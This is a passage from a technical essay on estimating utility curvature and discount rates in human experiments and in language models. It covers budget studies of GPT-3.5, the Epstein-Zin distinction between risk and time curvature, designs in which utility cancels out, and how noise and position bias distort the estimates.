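There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that curvature over time is as strong as the gambles imply. The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy pointed out in 2016 that adding up concave utilities can make it attractive to split a payment and delay half. With r = 0.74 and almost no discounting overnight, $10 today and $10 tomorrow have the same total utility as $144 today. Hardly anyone would value the two equally. If the chooser also consumes $20 a day from other sources, the $144 falls to about $23, so the problem is worst for a chooser that values each payment on its own, as a language model might.

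### GPT-3.5's budgets

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave budgets of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and divide 100 points in each of 25 rounds. In the time version, each point was worth between 10 cents and a dollar today, or a different amount in that range as a cheque payable in a month. The exchange rates varied at random.

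Three other versions used the same format. In the risk version, the model divided the points between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances for each. In the social version, it divided them between itself and a stranger, and in the food version, between meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each of the four versions 100 times, with 25 rounds per run, for 10,000 decisions in all. They also gave the same tasks to a representative sample of Americans.

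They fitted the function

α·x1^ρ + (1 − α)·x2^ρ

to the answers, where x1 and x2 are the two amounts, α is the weight on the first and ρ is the exponent, which equals 1 − r. (In the risk version, x1 is the larger of the two amounts.)

| Choice | Exponent ρ, GPT-3.5 | Exponent ρ, people | Weight α, GPT-3.5 | Weight α, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.508 | 0.618 |
| Time | 0.466 | 0.981 | 0.504 | 0.513 |
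| Self and stranger | 0.520 | 0.330 | 0.512 | 0.735 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.491 | 0.386 | 0.501 | 0.583 |

The people again had nearly linear utility over time (r = 0.02) and strongly concave utility under risk (r = 0.67). GPT-3.5 had an r of 0.53 over time and 0.51 under risk. At face value, these estimates fit the textbook assumption that one utility function governs both kinds of choice for GPT-3.5 but not for people.

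The weights on today's money give discount rates. GPT-3.5's weight of 0.504 implies that money in a month was worth 98.4% as much as money today (0.496/0.504), a yearly rate of about 21%. The human weight of 0.513 gives about 87%. If a chooser with GPT-3.5's fitted preferences answered an ordinary price list, a calculation that assumes linear utility would give about 51%, more than double the rate that accounts for curvature.

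Chen and colleagues mainly studied consistency. A model is inconsistent if it picks one division when it could have afforded a second, but picks the second when the first would have cost less. Their score is 1 if the choices contain no such contradiction, and a score of 0.9 means that the budgets would have to shrink by 10% to remove the contradictions. On choices over time, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 and people averaged 0.985. Changing the model's randomness setting or assigning it a different age, gender, education or ethnic group made no significant difference.

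The score over time fell sharply, to 0.884, when the questions stated how many points one dollar would cost instead of how many dollars one point would buy. The model also almost stopped reacting to the exchange rate. Offering 11 preset divisions instead of a free choice lowered the score to 0.908. Both changes also made people less consistent, but by a smaller amount. The researchers did not estimate preferences from either altered version because the answers were too inconsistent to describe with a utility function.

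### A rule of thumb that imitates curvature

All four of GPT-3.5's exponents are close to 0.5, even though its choices concerned gambles, delays, strangers and tomatoes. A simple rule would produce this. Let a point buy a dollars today or b dollars in a month, and let n be the number of points the model puts on today. Maximizing α(an)^ρ + (1 − α)(b(100 − n))^ρ gives

n/(100 − n) = (α/(1 − α))^(1/(1−ρ)) · (a/b)^(ρ/(1−ρ))

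With equal weights, the first factor is 1. With ρ = 0.5, the exponent on a/b is also 1, which leaves

n/(100 − n) = a/b

A chooser with square-root utility and no impatience divides its points in the same proportion as the exchange rates. At 80 cents and 20 cents, it puts 80 points on the first option and 20 on the second. No other exponent gives this result at every pair of rates. So a model that copies the proportions of the numbers in the prompt, without valuing money in any particular way, will appear to have square-root utility and no impatience.

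The fitted values in the table come very close to this rule. At 80 and 20 cents, the predicted allocation to the better option is 80 points under risk, 78 over time, 83 in the social version and 79 for food. Chen and colleagues also print a few answers to comprehension questions at these rates. GPT-3.5 answered 80 and 20 in the social version, 75 and 25 over time, and 70 and 30 for food. These answers look like a rough proportional rule with round numbers.

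This is an untested inference from the published estimates. It is compatible with the high consistency scores, because a square-root utility function would produce the same choices as the rule, so those choices never contradict each other. The rule would also help explain why the model did so much worse after the rewording. When a dollar costs 1.25 points today and 5 points in a month, following the proportions of the printed numbers favours the worse deal. Chen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the model falls back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format is unfamiliar.

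GPT-3.5's answers to simpler questions are another reason to doubt that it has a real preference for balanced payments. Someone with its fitted preferences should wait a year for any interest rate above about 51%. In Goli and Singh's study, GPT-3.5 chose the later payment only about 22% of the time, even at an interest rate of 200%. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, but a real preference should not depend so much on the format.

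A researcher could separate the rule from curvature by adding a payment that the model can't move. Suppose each of 100 points is worth $1 on either date and the model splits them evenly. The researcher could then add to the prompt that the user will receive another $40 on the later date, however the points are split. A patient chooser with concave utility would put 70 points on the sooner date and 30 on the later one, so that each date brings $70. A model that follows the exchange rates would still answer 50 and 50.

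### Newer models

Budget experiments on newer models seem to have left out choices over time. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave 25 budgets to versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, but only for risky and social choices. The average consistency scores under risk were 1.000 for GPT and DeepSeek, 0.980 for Qwen and 0.953 for Llama. In comparable experiments, people's average scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980.

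A perfect consistency score does not show how curved utility is, because a model scores 1 whether it puts every point on the better rate or divides its points in proportion to the rates. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes evaluating AI models without an answer key by testing whether their budget choices are consistent. It notes that the score can equal 1 even when the choices contain a contradiction, if two options cost exactly the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice. GPT-3.5's exponents are therefore a poor guide to current models.

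Some evidence suggests that language models tend to ignore curvature when they work through problems about time. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, included problems about spreading consumption over several periods. The intended solutions used concave power utility, but the models often used a linear function instead. A model that reasons this way about a convex time budget would compare the exchange rate with some interest rate and put everything on one date. If newer models do that, discount rates estimated by assuming linear utility need little correction for them. Running 45 budgets on a current model would cost little and would settle this better than the indirect evidence.

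### Are risk preferences time preferences?

Like the other human experiments in this section, a 2013 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues found much less curvature over time than under risk. The researchers gave each of 52 French students a series of choices between two options that closed in on the point of indifference. For risk, they looked for the sure amount that a student valued as much as a 25% chance of a larger prize and a 75% chance of a smaller one. For time, they looked for the amount today that the student valued as much as one payment today plus another in six months. Cheung's survey reports that utility was clearly concave for the gambles, while the choices over time were consistent with linear utility.

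The two tasks measured utility over different ranges of money, because the sure amount always lies between the gamble's two prizes, while the amount today can be larger than either of the payments it replaces. Cheung designed the Sydney lists partly to remove this difference, but the gap between the curvature measured from risky choices and from choices over time remained.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, tried to show the difference within a single task. They gave 80 students convex budgets in which each payment had a stated chance of arriving. Separate rolls of a ten-sided die settled the two payments, immediately after the students had made their choices. If p1 and p2 are the chances that the sooner and later payments arrive, discounted expected utility gives

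p1·u′(c1) = p2·R·D(k)·u′(c2)

Only the ratio of p1 to p2 matters, so students should divide their tokens the same way whether both payments are certain or both have a 50% chance of being paid.

The students chose differently when the payments were risky. With certain payments, 80.7% of allocations were all-or-nothing, compared with 26.1% when each payment had a 50% chance. Adding risk made students take less money on the sooner date at low interest rates and more at high ones. Ordinary probability weighting cannot explain this, because it gives two equal chances equal weights, which cancel. Halevy's version, in which the distortion also depends on the delay, could shift choices toward one date but not in opposite directions at different interest rates. When neither payment was certain, the students' choices were close to what discounted expected utility predicts. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded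 that people have a direct preference for certainty, and that utility under risk differs from utility over time.

Cheung (2015), one of several comments on *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* in the *American Economic Review*, pointed out that a separate die roll decided each payment. A student who puts all their tokens on one date has a 50% chance of getting nothing from them. Splitting the tokens lowers that chance to 25%. A student might therefore spread tokens over both dates to avoid depending on a single roll, not because they want smooth payments. In Cheung's experiments, the effect of risk fell by half when one lottery settled both payments. It disappeared with a price list, where each option has only one payment and there is nothing to spread.

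Thomas Epper and Helga Fehr-Duda showed that probability weighting can produce the same pattern if people apply it to the combined outcome of both rolls rather than to each payment separately. In the remaining comment, Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong, who later worked on the GPT-3.5 study, argued for models that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. In their 2015 reply, also titled *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger said the comments supported their main point, that measures of risk preference can't replace measures of the wish to smooth payments over time.

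The comments weaken the evidence from the risky budgets. But the finding that utility over time is nearly linear doesn't depend on those budgets, since it also appears when every payment is certain.

### Preferences with two kinds of curvature

The ordinary model uses the same curvature for risk and time, which the economist Philippe Weil called a "purely mechanical restriction". Economists have a standard alternative that gives a chooser a separate curvature for each. David Kreps and Evan Porteus set out the general theory in 1978, and in 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed the form that economists now use most.

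Let r now stand for curvature under risk and s for curvature over time. An Epstein-Zin chooser first turns each possible stream of payments into a single value:

V = (c1^(1−s) + D(k)·c2^(1−s))^(1/(1−s))

A large s means that the chooser dislikes uneven payments and needs a high return to move money from one date to the other. If several streams are possible, the chooser then reduces their values to one sure equivalent:

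CE = (p1·V1^(1−r) + p2·V2^(1−r) + …)^(1/(1−r))

Here p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities of the possible streams. When r = s, the powers cancel and the ranking is the same as under discounted expected utility. If some of the uncertainty resolves only later, the chooser applies the second formula to the uncertain future and uses the first to weigh the result against the present. The chooser then also cares when it learns the outcome, and if r is greater than s, it prefers to learn it early.

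This can reproduce much of what happened in the risky budgets. For example, a patient chooser with linear utility over time (s = 0) and an r of 0.5 under risk puts all its money on the date with the better rate when payments are certain. If it can instead have $20 on one date or $10 on each of two dates, and each payment has a separate 50% chance of arriving, the single payment is worth $5 to it and the split is worth $7.29. It will therefore split even if that means losing some interest. If one coin flip settles both payments, the split is also worth only $5, so the chooser has no reason to split.

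Andreoni and Sprenger had ruled out Kreps-Porteus and Epstein-Zin preferences because both reduce to expected utility when the dice are rolled before any payment. They were right about the reduction, but the expected utility is over whole streams of payments, so it can still favour spreading the risk when r differs from s, as the example shows. Still, these preferences cannot fully explain the effect of risk, because they imply that it should vanish when one lottery decides both payments, and half of it remained in Cheung's experiment.

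For single certain payments, Epstein-Zin preferences give x^(1−s) = D(t)y^(1−s). This is the indifference equation from the first section with s in place of r. It doesn't contain r, the curvature under risk, so gambles help correct a discount rate only if r and s happen to be equal. The table applies the estimates to a chooser who is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year, ignoring background consumption.

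| Source of the estimate | Curvature | Corrected discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, Danish adults | 0.74 | 11% |
| Gambles, Sydney students | 0.55 | 20% |
| Time budgets, GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 21% |
| Time budgets, San Diego students | 0.08 | 45% |
| Two-date price lists, Sydney students | 0.02 | 49% |
| Time budgets, San Diego students, refitted by Harrison, Lau and Rutström | −0.36 | 74% |

For people, the choice of method therefore matters more than the precision of any one estimate. Correcting the Danes' 25% discount rate with the San Diego curvature would lower it only to about 23%, while the joint estimate puts it at 10%.

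Recent GPT models' choices between gambles suggest a small correction to their linear-utility rates, but this correction is right only if r and s are equal. If they differ, the rates could need a large correction or none.

The same uncertainty affects work on language models' financial advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) fitted a model of lifetime saving to the wealth the advice recommended at each age and the share it recommended holding in stocks. The best fit had a risk aversion of 5.3 and a discount factor of 1.034. If that is a yearly factor, it gives next year's wellbeing about 3% more weight than this year's.

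But if a single curvature is used for both caution about stocks and willingness to shift spending between years, the discount factor may be compensating for the difference between the two. With a safe return of 2% and no other risk, a curvature of 5.3 and a discount factor of 1.034 imply that spending grows by about 1% a year. A curvature over time of 2 with no discounting would give the same growth.

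## Designs in which the value of money cancels out

The curvature estimates in the last section ranged from −0.36 to 0.74. In some designs, the researcher doesn't need to know r because both options offer the same payment. The payment's utility is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, whatever the payment is worth to the chooser.

### The same payment in different weeks

Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, introduced what they later called the direct method. The chooser compares an extra payment M every week for the first part of a year with the same M every week for the rest of it. The researcher moves the boundary until the chooser is indifferent. If that happens after week τ, then

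D(1)u(M) + … + D(τ)u(M) = D(τ+1)u(M) + … + D(52)u(M)

Dividing by u(M) leaves only discount weights:

D(1) + … + D(τ) = D(τ+1) + … + D(52)

Background consumption ω also cancels out if it is the same every week, because each payment M then adds the same utility, u(ω + M) − u(ω).

To turn the balancing week into a rate, suppose the yearly discount rate is a constant d, so that D(t) = q^t with q = (1 + d)^(−1/52). Summing both sides gives 1 − q^τ = q^τ − q^52, or

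q^τ = (1 + q^52)/2

With d = 50%, q^52 is 0.667, so q^τ must be 0.833. That gives τ = 52 × ln(0.833)/ln(0.667), or 23.4 weeks. The same formula gives the table's answer for monthly payments over 20 years.

| Yearly discount rate | Balancing week (of 52) | Balancing month (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.0 | 120 |
| 5% | 25.7 | 92 |
| 11% | 25.3 | 66 |
| 35% | 24.1 | 28 |
| 50% | 23.4 | 20 |
| 100% | 21.6 | 12 |

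The two choosers from the first section agree about every pair of single payments, but they differ when offered $100 a week in either weeks 1 to 24 or weeks 25 to 52. The one with linear utility and a 50% discount rate takes the earlier run, while the one with r = 0.74 and an 11% rate takes the later one.

There can be a gap between the two runs of payments. In an example from the Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch economics institute, someone values €10 a week in weeks 11–20 as much as €10 a week in weeks 42–52. The later run has eleven payments instead of ten and comes about 31 weeks after the first, which implies an annual discount rate of roughly 17%.

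### What the direct method found in people

The 2016 experiment offered 104 Dutch students €20 a week over a 52-week horizon, and paid one student per session for one choice. Cheung estimates a discount rate of 35%, not significantly different from a joint estimate that took curvature from gambles. Cheung reads this as indirect evidence that curvature is the same under risk and over time, contrary to the experiments that measured the two separately.

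I would not put much weight on that agreement, because the measurement is delicate.

A balancing point at week 23 implies a rate of 59%, one at week 24 implies 36%, and one at week 25 implies 17%. A small bias toward an even split would therefore lower the implied rate a lot.

Exponential discounting also fitted the students' choices best. This is evidence against a steep hyperbola but not a gentle one, which is hard to distinguish from an exponential over a single year. If both curves have a balancing week of 23.4, they reach a quarter of the year's total weight less than a day apart.

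A longer horizon helps with both problems. In *Discounting health and money*, Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018) interviewed 505 Paris residents aged 30 to 50 about the next 20 years. The payment was expressed as 20% more purchasing power, which removes expected inflation from the question. In one illustration, a 40-year-old prefers the extra money at ages 40–50 to 50–60, and at 40–45 to 45–60, but prefers 43–60 to 40–43. In the last question, the same person prefers 40–44 to 44–60. The balancing age, at which the earlier and later periods are equally attractive, is then taken as 43.5, which implies a discount rate of about 21%.

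The median rate was 6.5% for money and 2.2% for health, where the benefit was relief from mild back pain. Attema and colleagues suggest that the rates are low partly because utility cancels, and partly because people shown $250 now and $262.50 in a year see two similar sums and an obvious delay. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the option with the early benefit was always on the left, so a habit of picking the left option would have looked like impatience.

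The method assumes that each payment is worth the same whether or not there was one the week before, a condition called separability. In the 2016 experiment, separability held for 80% of the students. A preference for improvement over time would violate it, and may be one reason why about 30% of the Parisians had negative discount rates for money. Like other experiments with dated payments, the method also assumes that the chooser spends each payment when it arrives. Someone who can save and borrow freely should take the run with the higher present value at the market interest rate, so the balancing week would reveal that rate.

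### Chances of a fixed prize

In *Avoiding the Curves*, Laury, McInnes and colleagues (2012) fixed the prize and varied the chance of winning it. They gave this task to the 103 American students whose joint estimate appeared earlier. In each of 20 rows, the students chose between a 50% chance of $200 in three weeks and a chance of $200 in 12 weeks that ranged from 50% to 64.7% across the rows. Dice settled the outcome on the day of the experiment, so only the payment was delayed.

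Let p1 and p2 be the sooner and later chances, and let t and t + k be the two dates. Setting the utility of winning nothing to zero, a chooser who follows expected utility is indifferent when

p1·D(t)·u(200) = p2·D(t + k)·u(200)

The prize cancels, leaving D(t + k)/D(t) = p1/p2. A student who is indifferent between a 50% chance of the prize in three weeks and a 51% chance in 12 weeks has a yearly discount rate of about 12%. Background consumption also cancels. In the joint estimate for these students, by contrast, the discount rate rose from about 14% to 20% as assumed daily background consumption went from zero to $10. The result also holds if winners spread their spending evenly over several days.

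The estimated discount rate was 12.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 19.7%. Joint estimation gave 14.1%, and assuming linear utility gave 55.5%. A third of the students with a single switching point chose the later lottery as soon as it offered a 50.1% chance of winning. They may have been very patient, but Cheung suggests that they may have noticed the better odds and neglected the delay. Laury and colleagues ran a second experiment with a cover sheet that stressed the dates. Just over 30% of students still switched that early, and the average rate was 11.3%.

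The match between 12.2% and 14.1% looks like strong support for both methods, but they share an assumption. Take an Epstein-Zin chooser, with curvature r under risk and s over time. For this chooser, the indifference condition becomes

p1/p2 = [D(t + k)/D(t)]^((1−r)/(1−s))

Curvature cancels only if r = s. Joint estimation and the probability-based design recover the discount function raised to the same power, so they have the same error when r and s differ. If the students had linear utility over time, a true rate of 55.5% and the r of 0.70 that their gambles implied, both methods would give about 14%. Cheung recommends avoiding probability-based designs because they assume that r = s and don't measure utility, so the assumption can't be checked.

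Probability weighting reintroduces curvature, through the probabilities instead of the money. The condition becomes w(p1)/w(p2) = D(t + k)/D(t), and the weights cancel out only if w is proportional to p over the range of probabilities in the questions. With the Zurich weights from the section on probability weighting, a student with a true rate of 12.2% would require a 51.7% chance, and the researcher would report a rate of 21%.

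Laury and colleagues combined all three tasks and estimated the Tversky-Kahneman parameter γ at 0.996, which implies almost no probability distortion, and the discount rate at 13.0%. The interval for γ ran from 0.80 to 1.19. Near even odds, values in that range could change a measured discount rate of 12.2% to anything from about 10% to 15%.

### Matching a delay to a probability

*Non-parametric test of time consistency* (Takeuchi, 2011) uses two questions about the same pair of sums, a smaller sum X and a larger sum Y. One finds the delay k at which Y is as good as X now. The other finds the probability p at which a chance of Y now is as good as X for certain. Under expected utility, the first answer means u(X) = D(k)u(Y) and the second means u(X) = p·u(Y), so D(k) = p.

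Suppose a chooser values $150 in a year the same as $100 now. If the chooser also needs at least a 90% chance of $150 to give up a sure $100, the discount factor is 0.90 and the annual discount rate is 11%. If a 66.7% chance is enough, the rate is 50%. This calculation requires only the ratio of u($100) to u($150), not a formula for u.

The method's drawback is that one option is certain. A chooser with linear utility and the Zurich weights would ask for an 85% chance, so a true rate of 50% would be measured as 18%. The method also requires r = s. Takeuchi's 56 American students chose between sums of $5 to $25, and according to Cheung the discount function fitted well for only 33 of them. For the others, assuming linear utility worked much better, which may mean that their gambles were a poor guide to their utility over time. The estimated yearly rate was 726%, perhaps because the sums were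 small, the sooner payment was immediate and the students had to name their own indifference values.

### Prompts for language models

No published study appears to have used any of these three designs on a language model. Nearly all the studies of delayed money described earlier compare one payment with another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reviews recent work that estimates models' preferences from lotteries, allocations and a simulated job search, and none of that work uses equal payments to cancel utility.

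The direct method is the best place to start, because it involves no gambles. A year of weekly payments is too coarse for recent models: every rate in *EconEvals* would put the balancing point between weeks 25 and 26. Monthly payments over 20 years spread the same rates over about 35 months. A prompt could read:

> You are choosing for Dana, whose other income will stay the same, after inflation, for 20 years. Dana spends all money in the month it arrives and cannot save or borrow. All payments are guaranteed and will rise with prices.
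> Option A: an extra $100 a month in months 1 to 66.
> Option B: an extra $100 a month in months 67 to 240.
> Answer with A or B only.

The search starts with the boundary at month 120 and halves the remaining range after each answer. If the model takes the early run, the boundary moves earlier. For a model with an 11% rate, the boundaries would be 120, 60, 90, 75, 67, 63, 65 and 66, which determines the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Each step needs perhaps 20 fresh conversations, half with the options swapped. A single chance majority can send the search the wrong way, so the researcher should finish by testing a grid of boundaries around the result to find where the model chooses the early run half the time.

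Swapping the order of the options matters most at the end of the search, when the model is close to indifferent between them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that moving an option can change the value a model attaches to it, but that this affects choices only near indifference. With an open-weight model, the researcher can follow their approach and read the internal scores for "A" and "B" directly. The balancing month is the one at which the early and late options have equal scores, averaged over both orders.

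Models may also solve the problem by arithmetic. Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce one model's explanation of its answers to their price list, which described the task as a classic test of discount rates and reported calculating a switching point from an assumed rate common in such experiments. The direct method is less familiar, but a model could still answer by counting payments, which would put the balance at month 120 and look like perfect patience. One check is to offer a choice between 12 monthly payments starting now and 13 starting in 15 years. A model that only counts payments will choose the 13, even if it discounts heavily in ordinary delay questions.

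Changing $100 to $10 or $1,000 should not change the balancing month. Adding the same payments to both options in months when neither pays should not change it either, which tests separability. That test requires options that leave some months free. For example, one option could pay in months 1 to 30 and the other in months 31 to 70, with the added payments in months 150 to 240. A version about relief from back pain would show whether the model gives the same discount rate when there is no market interest rate to apply.

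The researcher can also use the result to estimate curvature over time by adding an ordinary delay question under the same conditions. If $150 in a year is worth the same as $100 now, then 1 − s = ln(1 + d)/ln 1.5. A direct-method rate d of 11% gives s = 0.74, and a rate of 50% gives s = 0.

For the binary-lottery design, the prompt could be:

> You are choosing for Dana. A draw today decides whether Dana wins, and a bank guarantees the prize.
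> Option A: a 50% chance of $200, paid in 1 month.
> Option B: a 55% chance of $200, paid in 13 months.
> Answer with A or B only.

The search starts with a range of 50% to 100% for B's probability and repeatedly halves it, again with the options in both orders. Indifference at 55% means a 10% discount rate. To detect a model that chooses by the odds alone, the researcher can move B's payment to 20 years from now and offer a 50.1% chance of receiving it. Halving both options' probabilities tests for probability weighting, because expected utility predicts that their ratio at indifference will stay the same. With the Zurich weights, a true rate of 10% would appear as 16% in the original version and 24% in the halved one.

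Takeuchi's design needs two prompts with the same opening:

> Option A: $100 today. Option B: $150 in 12 months.

> Option A: $100 today. Option B: a 90% chance of $150 today, otherwise nothing.

The first search varies the delay, and the second varies the probability. If the second search ends at 66.7%, the model may be comparing expected values, in which case both probability-based designs would give the same discount rate as a calculation that assumes linear utility.

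## Noise, arithmetic and market rates that imitate preferences

A model that compares expected values would give consistent answers to both of Takeuchi's questions, but the resulting estimates would reflect its arithmetic. Random answers, compressed numbers, hard calculations and market interest rates can each also produce a believable r and discount rate that measure something other than preferences.

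### Random answers and the middle of the list

Suppose a model chooses at random on every row. On the ten-row Danish lottery list, it picks the safer lottery five times on average, like someone with an r between 0.15 and 0.41. On ten delay rows with interest rates from 1% to 50%, as in the joint test proposed earlier, it picks the sooner payment five times on average, like someone with a linear-utility rate between 7% and 10%. A researcher who counts choices and takes the midpoints would report an r of 0.28 and a corrected discount rate of about 6% for this model, both believable figures for a person.

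Partial noise pulls estimates in the same direction. Suppose a model follows its preferences in 60% of its answers and flips a coin in the other 40%, so that a fifth of its answers go against its preferences. With an r of 1.2, it would pick the safer lottery 6.8 times on average instead of eight, which would suggest an r of roughly 0.8. A true discount rate of 2.5% would look like about 4%, and a true rate of 25% would look like about 17%.

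The researcher decides where the middle of the list falls. If the delay rows ran from 10% to 100% in equal steps, choosing by coin flip would give a discount rate of 55%. Researchers can therefore test for noise by putting each row in a fresh conversation and adding high-interest rows. The model can't see the rest of the list, so its preferences can't depend on the range. If the added rows change the estimate, noise is responsible.

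The joint likelihood already has noise terms, but they assume that errors become rare when one option is clearly better. A model that sometimes ignores the options will make errors even in easy rows. Adding a lapse rate ε allows for this:

P(later) = (1 − ε)F((PV_later − PV_sooner)/ν) + ε/2

Rows with an obvious answer, such as $200 today against $190 in a year, show how large ε is.

### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

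The noise term can itself distort the estimate of r. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that when noise is added to expected utility in the usual way, the model can predict that, beyond some value of r, a more risk-averse chooser is more likely to take the riskier option.

In the 2015 version of the paper, Apesteguia and Ballester compare a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. Anyone with a risk-aversion coefficient r above 0.19 should prefer the sure $5. The table uses the power function and a noise term of 1.

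| r | Expected utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Predicted chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.19 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |

A chooser with risk aversion of r = 5 is far more cautious than one with r = 0.75, but the formula predicts that it will gamble twice as often. At high values of r, the power function brings the utilities of all sums above $1 close to zero. The difference in utility between the options shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the predicted choice approaches 50/50. A model that gambles in 33% of runs could therefore have an r of 2 or 0.32.

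This affects values of r that people have. In the Danish row with even odds, the two lotteries are equally good at r = 0.15, and the predicted chance of choosing the riskier one starts to rise as r passes 0.29. When Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated r from the 2008 Danish data, the usual formula gave 0.66 and an alternative gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Andersen and colleagues got their 0.74 from the ratio form of the choice probability. For someone indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year, raising r from 0.66 to 0.75 lowers the corrected discount rate from 15% to 11%.

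The alternative formula puts the noise on r instead of on the utilities:

P(riskier) = F((r* − r)/σ)

r* is the curvature at which the two lotteries are equally good, and σ is the size of the noise. Under this formula, the predicted chance of gambling always falls as r rises. But the formula also implies that nobody picks an option that is worse at every r, so it still needs a lapse rate.

Discount rates have a similar problem when both payments are in the future, because heavy discounting shrinks the value of both. Apesteguia and Ballester found that this matters only when the payments are very far off. On the Danish delay choices, the two approaches gave almost the same discount rate, 27% and 26%, assuming linear utility. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) introduced a model of this kind that covers both risk and time preferences. Fitting a language model's lottery answers both ways is an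 easy check, since a large gap between the two values of r would mean the estimate depends on the noise formula.

### Reading a model's internal scores as utilities

With an open-weight model, a researcher can avoid sampling noise altogether. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the scores for "A" and "B" determine how likely it is to give each answer:

P(A)/P(B) = e^((score of A − score of B)/temperature)

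Economists use the same formula for people, but they have to infer the utilities from choices. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of seven open models directly and treated those scores as utilities. For five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they used repeated answers instead.

Each question offered two investments, described by their expected return and standard deviation in percent, and the model answered with one letter. Buchanan and Foster fitted

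V = mean − β(SD² + mean²)

where a larger β means more risk aversion. They chose a formula in which β is a simple multiplier because this avoids the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester had found.

All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between an investment that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, a chooser with a β above 0.0046 takes the second, safer one. Qwen3-8B would take the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one. If the investment is all of the user's wealth, β corresponds to an r of about 200β at returns near zero, so the models' r would run from about 0.6 to 2.3. Recent GPT models had an r near zero in token lotteries, but both the models and the tasks differ. A one-letter answer leaves no room to calculate, and the investment wording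 may prompt the caution typical of financial advice.

β depended heavily on the prompt. Replacing full sentences with a compact layout lowered β for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. Asking four models to reason first raised β in two and lowered it in the other two.

The scores also failed two tests that utilities should pass. Two identical investments should get equal scores, but several models, including Gemma 4, almost always favoured one label. Adding a third investment that is worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, but it did in every model, by a factor of roughly 15 for Gemma 4 and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

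The open models still always chose an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk, whatever the order of the options. But when the choice required a trade-off between risk and return, position alone decided 14% of choices, and this rose to 42% when the two investments were about equally good. Easy rows therefore understate the noise near the switching point, which is where estimates of r and the discount rate come from. Asking every question in both orders and counting how often the model picks the same position twice would measure this noise better.

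Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude by adjusting its weights until the score differences matched the formula for a target β. They added training to reduce the effects of position and irrelevant options. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their method estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 on questions outside the training set. Both estimates differ from their targets by more than the standard errors can explain, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. So the method can recover a risk attitude that a model has, at least from questions of the same form. A researcher could test joint estimation the same way, by training a model to have a known r and discount rate.

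### Fitting mistakes alongside preferences

In October 2026, Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and several kinds of mistake together. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games about shared resources, each lasting one to five rounds. Their behavioural model has weights for the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also has a lapse rate, a tendency to repeat the last move, a measure of how closely choices follow value, a discount on later rounds, and a probability of considering only the current round.

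The discounting and planning parameters are easy to confuse. Suppose a model ignores later rounds in 30% of its decisions and gives them full weight in the rest. A researcher who leaves out the planning parameter will conclude that the model discounts later rounds, even though they follow immediately in the same conversation. The researcher can distinguish the two by increasing the future gain. A model that discounts the future will choose the later gain once it is large enough, while one that sometimes fails to look ahead will still take the immediate gain in about 30% of cases. The same check works on a price list, where the researcher can raise the later sum from $150 to $1,000 and see whether the impatient answers disappear.

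The joint model predicted unseen choices better than models that assumed optimal planning, but Abels and colleagues caution that fitting all the parameters together does not guarantee a unique split between preferences and mistakes. Preferences estimated from standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict how the AI models played. When the AI models had no persona, their questionnaire answers suggested that they weighted the partner's payoff roughly as much as their own, but the weight estimated from the games was close to zero. The mismatch remained in the final round, with no later rounds to plan for. A discount rate estimated from a price list may likewise fail to predict how an AI model handles delay in a longer task.

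### Compressed numbers

A model may also distort amounts and delays before it weighs them. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) recorded the internal activations of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as they read numbers from 1 to 1,000 and durations from one second to one year. The activations for 100 and 200 would be ten times as far apart as those for 10 and 20 if the spacing were linear, and equally far apart if it were logarithmic.

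Logarithmic spacing fitted both numbers and durations better than linear spacing did in all later layers of both models. For numbers in Llama's best-fitting layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for linear spacing. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern for numbers.

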